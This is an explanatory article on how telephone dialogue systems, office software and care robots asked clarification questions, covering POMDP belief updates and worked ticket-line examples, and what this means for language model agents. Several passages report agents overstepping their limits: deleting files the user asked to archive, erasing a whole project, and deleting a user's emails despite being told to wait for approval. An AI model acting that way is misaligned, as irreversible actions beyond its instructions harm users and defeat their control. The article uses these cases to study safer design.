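# What research on robots and dialogue systems that ask for clarification offers the design of language model agents

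## Three research traditions on machines that ask questions

A system asks a clarification question to find out what a person meant or wants before it acts. From the late 1990s to the 2010s, researchers studied when and how a telephone service, an office program or a robot should ask one. The same problem now arises for language model agents, which carry out a person's request in steps by calling tools, writing code or directing a robot. The older systems mostly chose from goals and actions that a designer had listed in advance. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent, so findings that depended on such a list may not apply to it.

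### One request and three ways to handle it

Suppose a person types "delete the old reports in the shared folder" to an agent that can open and change a team's files. "Old" might mean more than a year old or replaced by a newer version. "Reports" might mean every document in the folder or only those with that word in their names, and "delete" might mean moving files to the trash or erasing them for good.

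The agent can guess that "old" means unchanged for a year, delete whatever matches and report that it has finished. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, observe that models given an incomplete query often commit to one interpretation and produce a confident wrong answer. They studied question answering, where a bad guess does no damage beyond the answer itself, but a bad guess about files can do a great deal. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 76 of them the model pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went beyond the scope of the task. Of the reports that showed whether the user could repair the harm, 40% described harm that was beyond recovery. The collection covers only cases of misuse,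 so it doesn't show how often agents fail. Some of the instructions were also clear, so a clarification question might not have helped. One agent, for example, deleted all of a project's code when told to delete only the files it had created.

The agent can ask instead. In a similar example from OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI advises the assistant to work out which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask "as appropriate". The qualification matters because the person has to answer each question, and the work stops if they are away. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also expects an agent to fill in the details of an underspecified instruction by itself while controlling its side effects, which it would fail to do if it asked about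 every loose word.

Or the agent can do a reversible part first. It can search the folder, list the files that fit each meaning of "old", perhaps move the most likely ones into a holding folder, and ask only before erasing anything. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper on office software, recommended something similar: under uncertainty, a program should prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly, to spare the user laborious undoing. Current designs take a similar approach. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user commits them. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) prints instructions that let an agent edit local files freely but require it to check with the user before deleting any. Those instructions also require a check before actions that affect shared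 systems. That includes moving the reports to a holding folder, because a colleague who opens the shared folder will find them missing even if the agent could put them back.

The order of steps can determine how much harm a mistake does. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe models asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. The models cancelled first, then found that no suitable seat existed. They could have looked up the seats beforehand without any harm to the traveller.

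### What an agent can do, and what a designer can list

A model acts on files through tool calls, which are structured messages in which the model names a tool, such as a file search, and supplies its inputs. A surrounding program, the harness, runs the call and returns the result to the model, which can then make another call.

A system's action space is the set of things it can do next, including asking a question and doing nothing. The space is enumerable if a designer can list its members, or generate them from a fixed schema, before the system runs. An enumerable space can still be very large. For example, an automated travel phone line that covers 1,000 cities can produce 999,000 different questions from the single template "From this city to that one?", and its designer knows the form and possible contents of every question before the first call.

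Coding agents, by contrast, have only a handful of tools, but one of these is usually a shell, which runs any command the model writes. Zhong and colleagues point out that a filter meant to stop deletions would have to block several standard commands, a Python function and countless other ways to delete, and that a single program can have different effects depending on its inputs. The agent's questions, like its shell commands, are free text.

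Some agents fall between these cases because a designer can list their tools but not all the inputs those tools might receive. Liu and colleagues tested models in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools, and sorted the tools by effect: 246 look something up, 119 verify something and 176 change the state of the environment. A designer can mark "send email" as an action to be careful with, even without foreseeing every email an agent might write.

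### The three traditions

The oldest tradition studied conversation between people. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, had been publishing with various co-authors since 1986 on how speakers confirm that they have understood each other. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) argue that asking a question takes more than uttering it, because the listener may miss it, mishear it or misunderstand it. Speakers therefore look for evidence of understanding before they move on, a process Clark and Brennan call grounding. They note that grounding works differently in casual gossip and in calls to directory assistance. They took most of their examples from recorded conversations.

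Interface designers came to the problem through a dispute in the late 1990s over whether software should act on the user's behalf or give users better controls for acting themselves. Hearst's *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, the introduction to a set of essays from September 1999, described a possible compromise in which the person and the computer each contribute what they do best at the right moment. In mixed-initiative interaction, either side can take the next step, ask a question or interrupt, and designers had to make the software helpful without making it a nuisance. Horvitz's program LookOut read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on the benefits and drawbacks of each option, it waited, asked the user or went ahead and filled in an appointment. It opened the calendar at the relevant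 week when it could not identify a day, and it apologised and disappeared when the user ignored its question.

Engineers of telephone and robot dialogue systems had a more basic problem: their machines misheard people. They addressed it in the dialogue manager, the part of a system that tracks the conversation and chooses what to say next. In *Spoken Dialogue Management Using Probabilistic Reasoning*, Roy, Pineau and Thrun (2000) built a dialogue manager on a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model of choosing actions over time when the true state, in this case what the user intended, can only be inferred from noisy evidence. They found that under equal noise their manager made fewer mistakes than one that ignored this uncertainty, and that it adjusted its behaviour as speech recognition got worse.

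Pineau, Montemerlo and colleagues (2003), in *Towards robotic assistants in nursing homes*, used a controller of this kind in Pearl, a robot that reminded elderly people of appointments and walked them there. In one exchange, the speech recognizer returned "go to the that pretty good what", and Pearl asked where it should go. The recognizer returned the reply as "that that hello be". Pearl then asked the person to confirm the place, and set off once the recognizer returned "the bedroom".

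Probabilistic managers of this sort never became the norm in robotics. *A Survey on Dialogue Management in Human-Robot Interaction* (Reimann, Kunneman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 68 papers from 2005 onwards and classed 45 of the dialogue managers as handcrafted, 12 as probabilistic and 11 as a mixture. It found 24 systems that could ask for confirmation and 17 that could ask clarification questions, but most of the papers mentioned neither ability.

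The traditions overlapped. The bibliography attached to Horvitz's *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction* (1999) lists a 2001 paper, written with T. Paek, on clarification in spoken language systems. Experiments on robots that ask people for help drew on all three traditions. In *Robot, asker of questions* (2003), Fong, Thorpe and Baur had eight volunteers use a handheld computer to drive a wheeled robot around a cluttered laboratory while the robot asked them questions such as "Can I drive through?". When volunteers complained of repeated questions, the researchers proposed a better dialogue manager that would take timing and the user's preferences into account. When a volunteer said that a question needed more detail, the researchers treated this as a problem of grounding. Following research on interruption, they used a blinking light to announce each question so that the driver could choose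 when to answer. They saw their work as close to mixed-initiative interaction, but thought that neither it nor research on adjustable autonomy fully covered a robot and a person working as peers.

### Four reasons for asking

A system may need to ask a question for any of four reasons. Discussions of clarification often conflate these reasons, although each calls for a different question.

| Reason | How it could arise with the old reports | A suitable question |
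| --- | --- | --- |
| The system misheard | The person speaks the request, and the recognizer returns "gold reports" | "Did you say 'old reports'?" |
| The request has several meanings | "Old" could refer to age or to version | "Everything from before last year, or only reports with a newer version?" |
| The user has not decided | The person wants a tidier folder and has not thought about which reports to keep | "These twelve are the only record of a finished project. Do you want to keep them?" |
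| The system lacks knowledge or permission | The files belong to a colleague | "May I erase reports that someone else wrote?" |

Clark and Brennan separate mishearing from ambiguity by distinguishing a listener who noticed that someone spoke, one who heard the words correctly, and one who understood what the speaker meant. Repeating the sentence helps the first listener, but not an agent that has read "old reports" correctly and still cannot tell which files the person means.

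Undecided users are a harder case because they don't have an answer yet. A POMDP dialogue manager is designed on the assumption that the user already has one of several possible goals and that questions will reveal which. But if asked whether "old" means age or version, a user who has never thought about it may pick an answer on the spot that they would change after seeing the actual files.

Understanding a request is separate from having permission to act on it. An agent may know exactly which files a person means and still need approval to erase them. It also has to remember the terms of that approval. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) recounts a case in which an agent deleted a user's emails after she had told it to wait for her approval. By her account, the agent had summarised its conversation history and lost the instruction. A better question at the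 start would not have helped, because she had already given the instruction before the work began.

Research on dialogue management mostly dealt with mishearing. In *Learning User Models with Limited Reinforcement*, Doshi and Roy also name ambiguous phrases as a source of uncertainty, but on the robot Pearl the uncertainty came mainly from the speech recognizer and from estimates of where the robot and the person were. Conversation research covered both hearing and meaning. Interface designers mostly studied uncertainty about the user's goals. This is the closest match to a request with several meanings, although LookOut's user had often made no request. Research on help-seeking robots mainly dealt with lack of knowledge. Fong and colleagues' robot had heard its driver correctly but needed a judgement about a gap or a safety limit. None of the three traditions focused mainly on users who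 hadn't decided what they wanted.

An agent may also find a reason to ask partway through a task. In 97 of the 263 task pairs that Liu and colleagues built, the model could discover the reason to hold back only by using its tools. In the shared folder example, the agent might find that somebody edited a three-year-old report this morning.

### When a finding carries over

A finding applies to a language model agent if the conditions that produced it also hold for the agent. Any account of a finding therefore has to state those conditions, and a single experiment may have several conditions, only some of which apply to the agent.

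Pineau and colleagues ran Pearl's controller with two sets of penalties. One penalized every action equally, and the other penalized a spoken question less than a wrong movement. With the second set, the robot used confirmation questions more judiciously and made significantly fewer errors, especially with people whose speech the recognizer handled badly. The result depended on a recognizer that often failed, 516 possible states, a fixed hierarchy of actions and penalties that the designers supplied. An agent that receives the request about the old reports as typed text has no recognition errors to correct, and nobody has listed its states or actions. But asking a question still does much less harm than erasing the wrong files. The experiment gives some reason to penalize questions less than irreversible actions, but it doesn't suggest that Pearl's planner would work in a shell.

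The complaints that Fong and colleagues recorded need the same treatment. Some of their volunteers grew tired of questions and began to ignore them, but those volunteers were steering a robot through clutter and had to stop to answer. Someone who has handed a folder to an agent and turned to other work has no robot to steer, though a question may still break their concentration or sit unread for an hour while the agent waits.

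## Keeping a probability for each thing the user might want

The CMU Communicator, an experimental telephone service for booking trips, once asked a caller for their full name, and the speech recognizer transcribed the answer as "Athens in Akron". The system then asked whether the caller meant the Athens in Georgia or the one in Greece. It didn't accept "neither" as an answer, so the caller said Georgia, and the system began to book a flight from Athens. *A case study of applying decision theory in the real world* (Williams, 2010) reprints this conversation to show how one recognition error can spoil every later turn. A conventional dialogue system keeps only its best guess about what the caller wants, so it has no recorded alternatives if that guess is wrong.

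Recognition errors were common even in commercial services. Williams reports that in telephone systems AT&T ran for its customers, the recognizer got 92.1% of answers right after a yes/no question but only 77.6% after a question about a city and state. Some callers said things the recognizer had no entry for, or spoke to a colleague in the room. In *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) estimate that 15% to 30% of words are misrecognized in places such as cars and public spaces.

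Researchers who used POMDPs accepted that the system would mishear. Their dialogue managers kept a probability for each thing the caller might want, updated all the probabilities after every turn, and used them all to choose the next action.

### The parts of the model

Young and colleagues define a POMDP by eight parts. The examples here come from a telephone line that sells tickets.

| Part | What it is | Example |
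|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states, exactly one of which is true | The caller wants to go from London to Boston |
| A | The actions open to the system | Ask for a city, confirm a city, issue a ticket |
| T | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | A caller who wants Boston almost always still wants it one question later |
| R | The reward for taking an action in a state | +10 for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one |
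| O | The observations the system can receive | The words that the recognizer returns |
| Z | The probability of each observation, given the new state and the action | How often the recognizer returns "Austin" when the caller said "Boston" |
| γ | A discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards | At 0.95, a reward one turn away counts for 95% of its value |
| b₀ | The belief state at the start | Every journey is equally likely |

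Because the system never observes the true state, it keeps a belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state. It uses this belief to choose an action, which earns a reward and may change the state. The system then receives a new observation and updates its belief. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every belief state, and planning means searching for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

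A Markov decision process (MDP) is the simpler, fully observable version. It assumes that the system always knows the true state, so it has no observations or belief state. Most of the experiments compared a POMDP with an MDP for the same task.

In *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management*, Williams, Poupart and Young adapted the model to conversation by splitting the hidden state into three parts. The goal, g, is what the caller wants overall, such as a ticket from London to Boston. The utterance, u, is what the caller actually said in the latest turn, which may differ from what the recognizer returned. The history, h, records whatever the designer thinks matters about the conversation so far, such as whether the caller has confirmed the departure city. The history is hidden too, because a system that may have misheard the caller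 can't be sure what was confirmed.

After each turn, the system computes its new belief. In the form that Young and colleagues give:

b′(g′, u′, h′) = η · P(o′ | u′) · P(u′ | g′, a) · Σ_g P(g′ | g, a) · Σ_h P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) · b(g, h)

A prime marks the new turn, a is the system's last action, o′ is what the recognizer has just returned, and η is a constant that makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The remaining factors do the following work:

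- P(o′ | u′) is the probability that the recognizer returns o′ when the caller said u′. All the errors of hearing enter here.
- P(u′ | g′, a) is the probability that a caller with goal g′ says u′ in response to the system's last action. In one of Williams's examples the recognizer offers two readings of a reply, and this factor lifts "to Boston" above a reading with a higher score, because "to Boston" answers the question that the system had asked.
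- P(g′ | g, a) is the probability that the goal has changed. Many systems assume it never does, though a caller who learns that there are no direct flights may well settle for an indirect one.
- P(h′ | g′, u′, h, a) updates the record of the conversation. In the system that Williams and colleagues built, a city that the caller has mentioned once counts as unconfirmed, and a city mentioned more than once counts as confirmed.
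- b(g, h) is the old belief, which carries the evidence from all earlier turns into the new one.

The equation treats the recognizer's output as depending only on what the caller has just said, so each output counts as new evidence even if the recognizer misheard the same word a moment ago. If the goal also stays fixed and the system repeats its question, the update multiplies each city's old probability by the chance of hearing this word from someone who wants that city, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

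### Two weak hearings of one word

A recognizer usually attaches a confidence score to its result, an estimate of the probability that the result is correct. Conventional systems discard any result that scores below a fixed threshold. Williams describes a system with a threshold of 0.40 whose recognizer returns the correct word twice, both times with a score below that threshold. The system discards both results, so after two turns it has gained no information about what the user wants.

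A belief state keeps the evidence from both hearings. Suppose the ticket line covers 100 equally likely cities and the recognizer returns "Boston" with a score of 0.35. Williams's method gives Boston a belief of 0.35 and spreads the remaining 0.65 evenly over the other 99 cities, about 0.0066 each. After a second hearing with the same score, Boston has a weight of 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225, while the other 99 cities share a weight of 99 × 0.0066², or about 0.0043. Boston's share of the total is 0.1225 / 0.1268, or roughly 97%. The belief rises this much because two unrelated mishearings would rarely produce the same wrong city out of 99.

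This calculation assumes that the recognizer's errors are spread across many words. If it tends to confuse Boston with Austin, so that half of the remaining 0.65 belongs to Austin, the same two hearings raise the probability of Boston to only about 53%. A designer therefore has to know which words the recognizer confuses, as well as how often it errs.

Recognizers also return lower-ranked results, which conventional systems ignore. *Spoken dialog systems as an application of POMDPs* (Williams, 2010), a set of talk slides, gives an example in which the first list of results is Boston (0.50), Austin (0.20) and Jackson (0.10), and the second is Tucson (0.20) and Austin (0.10). Austin tops neither list, but with 100 equally likely cities and the leftover probability spread in the same way as before, the belief in Austin after the second list is about 77%. According to Williams, when the top result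 is wrong, the right one appears further down the list about half the time.

No threshold solves the problem. Williams reports a correct acceptance rate of 60.3% and a false acceptance rate of 4.9% for AT&T's question about a city and state. A higher threshold would have rejected more errors but also more correct answers.

### The ticket line with three cities

Williams illustrates the method with a ticket line serving three cities. A caller can want any of six journeys, from one of the three cities to one of the other two. The caller can say 18 different things: a city by itself, a city with "from" or "to", a complete journey, "yes", "no", or nothing. The system also tracks two slots, or named blanks in the request, for the departure city and the destination. Each slot can be unasked, filled or confirmed, which gives nine possible histories, and a marker records whether this is the first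 turn. Multiplying 6 goals by 18 utterances, 9 histories and 2 values of the marker gives 1,944 states. The recognizer returns one result with no confidence score, so there are 18 possible observations, one for each thing the caller could have said.

The system earns 10 points for the right ticket, loses 10 for the wrong one, and loses 1 for each question. Williams and colleagues describe the same test-bed in more detail. The system has 16 possible actions, including giving up, which loses 5 points. It loses 3 points for confirming a city that the caller hasn't mentioned and 100 for greeting the caller after the first turn, a penalty that serves as a design rule.

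They compared the POMDP with an MDP that did the same task but kept only one hypothesis about each city. The POMDP averaged more points at every rate of recognition errors they tried, and Williams reports that its lead grew as errors became more common. When half of the recognition results were wrong and there was no confidence score, the POMDP averaged 0.7 points per conversation and the MDP averaged −3.1, not far above the −5 that a system gets by giving up immediately. Adding a very informative confidence score raised the POMDP's average to 3.2, so in this test the belief state helped more than the confidence score did.

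The simulated callers and errors followed the same probabilities that the planner used. The experiment therefore shows how much planning can gain when the model of callers and errors is exactly right, but not how much of that gain would remain if the model were wrong. Williams's slides give some evidence from larger systems, in four comparisons between tracking one dialogue state and tracking several. Task completion rose from 88% to 91% in a room reservation system, and from 66% to 79%, 67% to 73% and 65% to 84% in three tourist information systems.

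A designer can also use a belief state without having a planner control the whole conversation. Williams and colleagues took three dialogue managers hand-written as flow charts and calculated the expected return from each step in every possible state. During a conversation, the system then jumped to whichever step had the highest expected return under its current belief, even where the flow chart had no arrow to that step. All three managers improved significantly across a range of error rates. If the model is correct, this procedure can't do worse on average than the original flow chart.

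### Looking one question ahead, and two

An even smaller ticket line shows why it matters how far ahead a system plans. Its three destinations, Austin, Boston and Jackson, are equally likely, and its only question is "Which city?". The recognizer returns the right city 70% of the time and each of the wrong cities 15% of the time. As before, the system gets 10 points for the right ticket, −10 for the wrong one and −1 for each further question, with no discount for later turns.

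The recognizer returns "Boston". The belief is now 0.70 for Boston and 0.15 for each of the others. A ticket to Boston has an expected value of 0.70 × 10 − 0.30 × 10 = 4.0.

Suppose the system may ask one more question and must then issue a ticket. It hears "Boston" again with a probability of 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.535. The belief in Boston rises to 0.49 / 0.535 = 0.916, and a ticket is worth 0.916 × 10 − 0.084 × 10 = 8.32. It hears "Austin" with a probability of 0.70 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.2325. Boston and Austin are then tied at 0.105 / 0.2325 = 0.452, and a ticket to either is worth 0.452 × 10 − 0.548 × 10 = −0.97. The figures for "Jackson" are the same, so the total chance of a tie is 0.465.

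The average is 0.535 × 8.32 + 0.465 × (−0.97) = 4.0, and subtracting 1 for the question leaves 3.0. That is less than the 4.0 for issuing the ticket now, so a planner that looks one question ahead issues the Boston ticket. The question doesn't raise the average because no answer leads to a better ticket. Another "Boston" supports the choice the system would have made anyway, and a different city produces only a tie.

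The result changes if the system may ask up to two more questions. It will ask the second only if the first leaves a tie, because that is when another question would help most.

| Next word heard | Probability | Issue a ticket now | Ask once more, then issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Boston" | 0.535 | 8.32 | 7.32 |
| "Austin" or "Jackson" | 0.465 | −0.97 | 3.0 |

The 3.0 in the lower row comes from calculating one step beyond the tie. Suppose Boston and Austin are tied. The next word is one of those two with a probability of 0.797, and that city's probability then rises to 0.794. The next word is "Jackson" with a probability of 0.203, and all three cities then have a probability of one third. The chance of issuing the right ticket is therefore 0.797 × 0.794 + 0.203 × 0.333 = 0.70. A ticket at that point is again worth 4.0, and subtracting 1 for the question gives 3.0.

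The plan as a whole is worth −1 + 0.535 × 8.32 + 0.465 × 3.0, or about 4.85, so a planner that looks two questions ahead asks. It issues the right ticket 82% of the time instead of 70%, and asks just under one and a half questions on average. Allowing a third question raises the value to about 5.44. With the discount factor of 0.95 that Williams and colleagues used, the two-question plan is worth about 4.46, so the planner still asks.

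Some researchers avoided long-range planning by choosing whichever action had the best immediate payoff, which Williams compares to setting the discount factor to 0. Unlike the planner that looks one question ahead, this kind ignores what the answer might bring. It values any question at −1, so in the tie between Boston and Austin it would issue a ticket, an action valued at −0.97, rather than ask. The designer has to correct for this by assigning separate values to questions, and Williams notes that finding suitable ones can take more trial and error. Horvitz's LookOut also made one decision at a time, by comparing a probability with thresholds.

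The penalties matter as much as the planning. In a second example from Williams's slides, a system must work out whether a user said "save" or "delete". Either action earns 5 points when it is right. The system loses 10 points if it saves something the user wanted deleted, and 20 if it deletes something the user wanted to save. If it couldn't ask, it should delete only when the probability of "delete" exceeded 62.5%. If each question takes away 1 point and the recognizer is wrong 30% of the time, the best policy is to save or delete when one of the two is very likely and ask otherwise.

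All of these gains depend on each hearing being new evidence. If a caller's accent makes the recognizer return "Boston" for "Austin" every time, a second "Boston" should leave the belief at 0.70. The system would then lose a point for each further question and gain no information.

### A robot in a nursing home

Roy and colleagues tested the idea on a robot called Florence Nightingale, or Flo, a prototype assistant for nursing homes and a forerunner of Pearl. People could ask Flo for the time, a medication schedule or the television listings, or send it to the kitchen or the bedroom. The microphone was on the robot, some distance from the person talking, and picked up background noise.

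Their model had 13 states representing what the user wanted, and 20 actions. Ten actions carried out requests, and ten asked for clarification or confirmation. An action that satisfied the user earned a large reward, and most wrong actions incurred a penalty of the same size. Questions incurred almost no penalty. Wrong movements incurred a heavier one, because a robot that leaves the room at the wrong moment does more harm than one that reads out the wrong television channel.

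Even this small model was too big to solve exactly until the researchers cut it to seven states. The exact planner then took 729 seconds, compared with less than a second for the approximate method they adopted. The approximation reduces the belief state to the most likely state and the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread and is zero when the system is certain.

This earlier paper includes the bedroom exchange that Pineau and colleagues printed for Pearl, but with Flo as the robot and the entropy shown at each turn. Flo asked its two questions at entropies of 0.86 and 1.84, and set off at 0.19. But the policy had no single entropy cut-off. In the next exchange, Flo left for the kitchen at 1.18 because the most likely state by then specified a destination.

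In 100 simulated conversations, the approximate POMDP averaged 230.7 points and a conventional MDP averaged 49.7, though the POMDP took longer to satisfy each request. Three people then tried both managers on the robot, in random order and without knowing which was which. They marked each of the robot's actions as correct, wrong, or "OK" if it was a relevant question.

| User | Errors per request, POMDP | Errors per request, MDP | Time per request, POMDP | Time per request, MDP |
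|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| 2 (recognized poorly) | 0.10 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 1.86 |
| 3 (recognized well) | 0.18 | 0.36 | 1.63 | 1.42 |

Speech recognition was worst for the second user. For that person, the POMDP manager took about a third longer than the MDP manager but made about an eighth as many errors. For the third user, whose speech the recognizer handled well, the two managers earned rewards at similar rates. Roy and colleagues describe this as the POMDP adjusting its policy automatically, but the planner had fixed the policy before anyone spoke to the robot. The policy prescribed more questions when the belief was more spread out, as it was when recognition was poor.

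A test with three users can't establish much, and Roy and colleagues call it preliminary. The errors also varied a great deal from request to request. For the second user, the MDP's average of 0.83 had a standard deviation of 1.56. The researchers found their manager "overly cautious" because it kept asking for verification until it was completely certain. They suggested penalizing each further question in a conversation more than the last. They also found the policy extremely sensitive to the model's parameters, which they had set by hand.

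Pineau and colleagues later repeated the comparison for Pearl and found the same pattern. They used speech from three people, one whose speech the recognizer handled well, one moderately well and one poorly. With the third person's speech, the MDP finished sooner because it asked no clarification questions, but its error rate was much higher. Pearl then completed 12 trials with six elderly residents of a retirement community. A badly adjusted recognizer had caused difficulties in earlier trials, and the team had responded partly by giving a larger role to the robot's touch screen, which bypasses the recognizer.

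### When the words are certain and the meaning is not

In all of these systems, the main source of doubt was a recognizer whose errors someone could count by transcribing recordings of callers and comparing the transcripts with the recognizer's output. Williams estimates that a few hundred conversations or fewer are generally enough to fit the models. Roy and colleagues set their probabilities by hand, but they could have measured them.

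In *Planning and Acting under Uncertainty* (2013, first presented in 2001), Zhang, Cai and colleagues built a POMDP for a virtual tour guide to the Forbidden City that took input from speech, keyboard and mouse. They found the observation probabilities the most complex part of the model, both because of recognition errors and because different people answer the same question differently, as does the same person at different times. The researchers wrote these probabilities by hand, relying heavily on the developer's experience.

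When a user types "delete the old reports in the shared folder", the agent receives those exact words, so P(o′ | u′) in the belief update becomes 1 for that sentence and 0 for every other, and it no longer adds any doubt. The agent still needs P(u′ | g′, a), the probability that a person with a particular aim would choose those words. To estimate it, the agent would need to know how often people who mean "more than a year old" write "old", and how often people who mean "replaced by a newer version" do. For the ticket line, Williams and colleagues could write down the equivalent probabilities from their experience of usability tests, because there were only six goals and 18 things to say. Someone can check whether a caller said "Boston" by listening to a recording, but finding out what the folder's owner meant by "old" requires asking the owner, who may not have decided.

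Repetition also stops helping. Suppose the two meanings of "old" are equally likely at first, and 60% of people who mean age would use the word, compared with 40% of people who mean version. After the request, the probability that the user means age is 60%. If the agent asks "Which reports?" and the user types "the old ones", the probability should stay at 60%, because the user chose the same word for the same reason. An agent that treated the reply as fresh evidence, as the ticket line treats a second "Boston", would raise the probability to 69% without having learned anything. To learn more, the agent has to ask a question that people with different aims would answer differently, such as whether to go by date or by version.

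A language model might be able to estimate how likely a person with a given aim is to write a given sentence, since it has learned from so much of what people write. Someone would still have to check those estimates against what users actually wanted, much as AT&T could check its recognizer against what callers had said. The model would also need a set of aims to compare. The ticket line had six, and Pearl's touch screen could offer only choices a designer had put there, but the request about the old reports comes with no such list.

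## What the older systems needed to have listed in advance

The ticket line had six goals, and the designers of the robot Flo gave it 13 states and 20 actions. The contrast with a general-purpose agent suggests a simple argument for setting these results aside:

1. Researchers computed POMDP policies over states and actions that a designer had listed.
2. A language model agent has no such list.
3. A policy computed over a list says nothing about a system that lacks one.

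Each premise needs checking, because dialogue systems did not stay as small as the ticket line.

### How dialogue systems outgrew short lists

Williams puts early systems at around 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 observations, with a designer filling in tables of probabilities and rewards. Young explains in *Using POMDPs for Dialog Management* that these systems stayed small because a policy has to give an action for every possible belief state, and exact methods of finding a policy fail when there are more than a few states and actions.

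A useful telephone service is much larger. Williams gives the example of a travel line with four slots, such as departure city and time of travel, each with 1,000 possible values. That makes 1,000⁴, or 10¹², possible goals, and about as many things a caller might say. A naive belief update goes through every combination of old goal, new goal, old utterance and new utterance, which takes about 10⁴⁸ steps, far too many to compute during a call.

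Researchers found two ways to shrink this calculation. One was factoring, which keeps a separate belief for each slot. Four slots of 1,000 values then need 4,000 probabilities instead of 10¹². But factoring assumes that the slots are largely independent, and often they aren't. Suppose a caller is equally likely to want Jason Wilson or Maria Williams. A system that stores first names and surnames separately records 50% for each of the four names, so it gives Jason Williams a 25% probability despite having no evidence for him.

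At any moment in a call, the caller has said nothing to distinguish most of the possible goals from one another. *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, by Young, Schatzmann and colleagues, describes a system that keeps those goals in one group, called a partition, with a single probability. The system splits the group only when the caller says something that separates its members. In the paper's tourist information service, for example, a request for a bar splits the group of all venues, and a designer's rule gives bars 40% of the group's probability.

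Williams gives an example from a voice dialler, a service that connects callers to a person they name. The system has heard "Jason" and has two partitions: everyone called Jason, with a probability of about 99%, and everyone else. The recognizer then returns two possible surnames, "Wilson" with a score of 0.6 and "Williams" with a score of 0.1. The system splits each partition into people named Wilson, people named Williams and everyone else, which makes six partitions. It divides the probability according to how likely each person was before the call, when Jason Williams was ten times as likely as Jason Wilson. It then multiplies each partition's probability by the recognizer's score and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

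| Person | Belief before the surname counts | Recognizer's score | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Williams | 0.1975 | 0.1 | 0.618 |
| Jason Wilson | 0.0198 | 0.6 | 0.371 |
| Any other Jason | 0.7702 | about 0.0003 per surname | 0.007 |
| Anyone else | 0.0125 | depends on the surname | 0.004 |

The recognizer scored "Wilson" six times as high, but the other man was ten times as likely to begin with, and that outweighed the score. Williams reports the starting beliefs, the two scores and the final 0.618. The 0.0003 is the value that reproduces his results, and it fits a directory of about 1,000 surnames.

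To keep the update fast, the system merges partitions when there are too many. Williams's example allows three partitions, so Jason Wilson goes back into a group with every other Jason except Jason Williams, and the group has a total probability of 37.8%. Young argues that partitions lose no accuracy as long as the system can split them on demand, but merging them does lose accuracy. Nearly all of that 37.8% belonged to Jason Wilson, and the system no longer has a record of this. If the caller repeats the surname, the system will split the group by the original proportions, which give Jason Wilson a fortieth of it, or about 1%, before it counts the new evidence.

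Partitions also require the user's goal to stay the same or change only in tightly controlled ways. Young and colleagues ensured this by defining a conversation as whatever it takes to satisfy one goal. Factoring lets goals change but loses the links between slots. In 2010 Williams knew of no technique that could handle unlimited values, changing goals and linked slots together. The restriction on changing goals matters for agents because their users often revise a request as they go. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) models the user's intent as a hidden state that changes after every turn.

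Apart from the problem of tracking goals, the planner had too many actions to choose from. A weather line that covers N cities can ask for the city, confirm any of the N cities, or give the forecast for any of them, which makes 1 + 2N actions, or 2,001 for 1,000 cities. Since there is rarely a reason to confirm any city except the most likely one, the designer can give the planner just three summary actions: ask for the city, confirm the most likely city, and give its forecast. The planner chooses among them using a few features of the belief, such as the probabilities of the top one or two goals.

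A separate routine turns the chosen summary action into a sentence. For a summary action called "implicit confirm", Young describes how the routine picks one detail that the caller has not confirmed and one that is still missing, and produces "You want a restaurant. What kind of food would you like?" The policy itself chooses only the kind of move to make next, based on how certain the system is, and contains nothing about restaurants or cities.

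### What the designer still wrote

By 2010, according to Williams, dialogue systems could handle a practically unlimited number of states, actions and observations. Researchers therefore planned over "listed" states and actions only in the sense that the designer supplied a schema that generated them. The list did not have to be short or written out one item at a time.

In the tourist service, the schema's rules specified that a venue has a name, a type and an area, that a restaurant also has a kind of food and a price range, and that the food can be Italian, Chinese or one of several other values. Apart from the database, these rules were the only part of the dialogue manager specific to tourism. The designers also wrote the summary actions and set the rewards, at −1 for each turn and +20 for recommending a venue that met all the user's constraints. Training the planner then required about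 100,000 conversations, too many for real callers, so the designers trained it with a simulated user whose goals followed the same schema.

Practitioners set the rewards partly by guesswork. Williams reports that they tried different values until the resulting policy looked reasonable. Some systems also limited the planner with hand-written rules, for instance so that it always verified a password before a caller could transfer money.

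### Whether an agent has anything like a list

As usually defined, a language model agent looks much like a telephone ticket-booking system. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, a 2025 survey, defines the agent's environment as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with states, actions, observations and rewards. But the agent's actions include generating content as well as using tools, so they can't all be derived from a schema.

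Many agents have no explicit belief state either. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) describes a common design that adds every action and observation to a history and relies on the model to infer the situation from it. Such an agent does not store a probability for each goal. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that existing POMDP solvers cannot be applied to goals and conversations in natural language.

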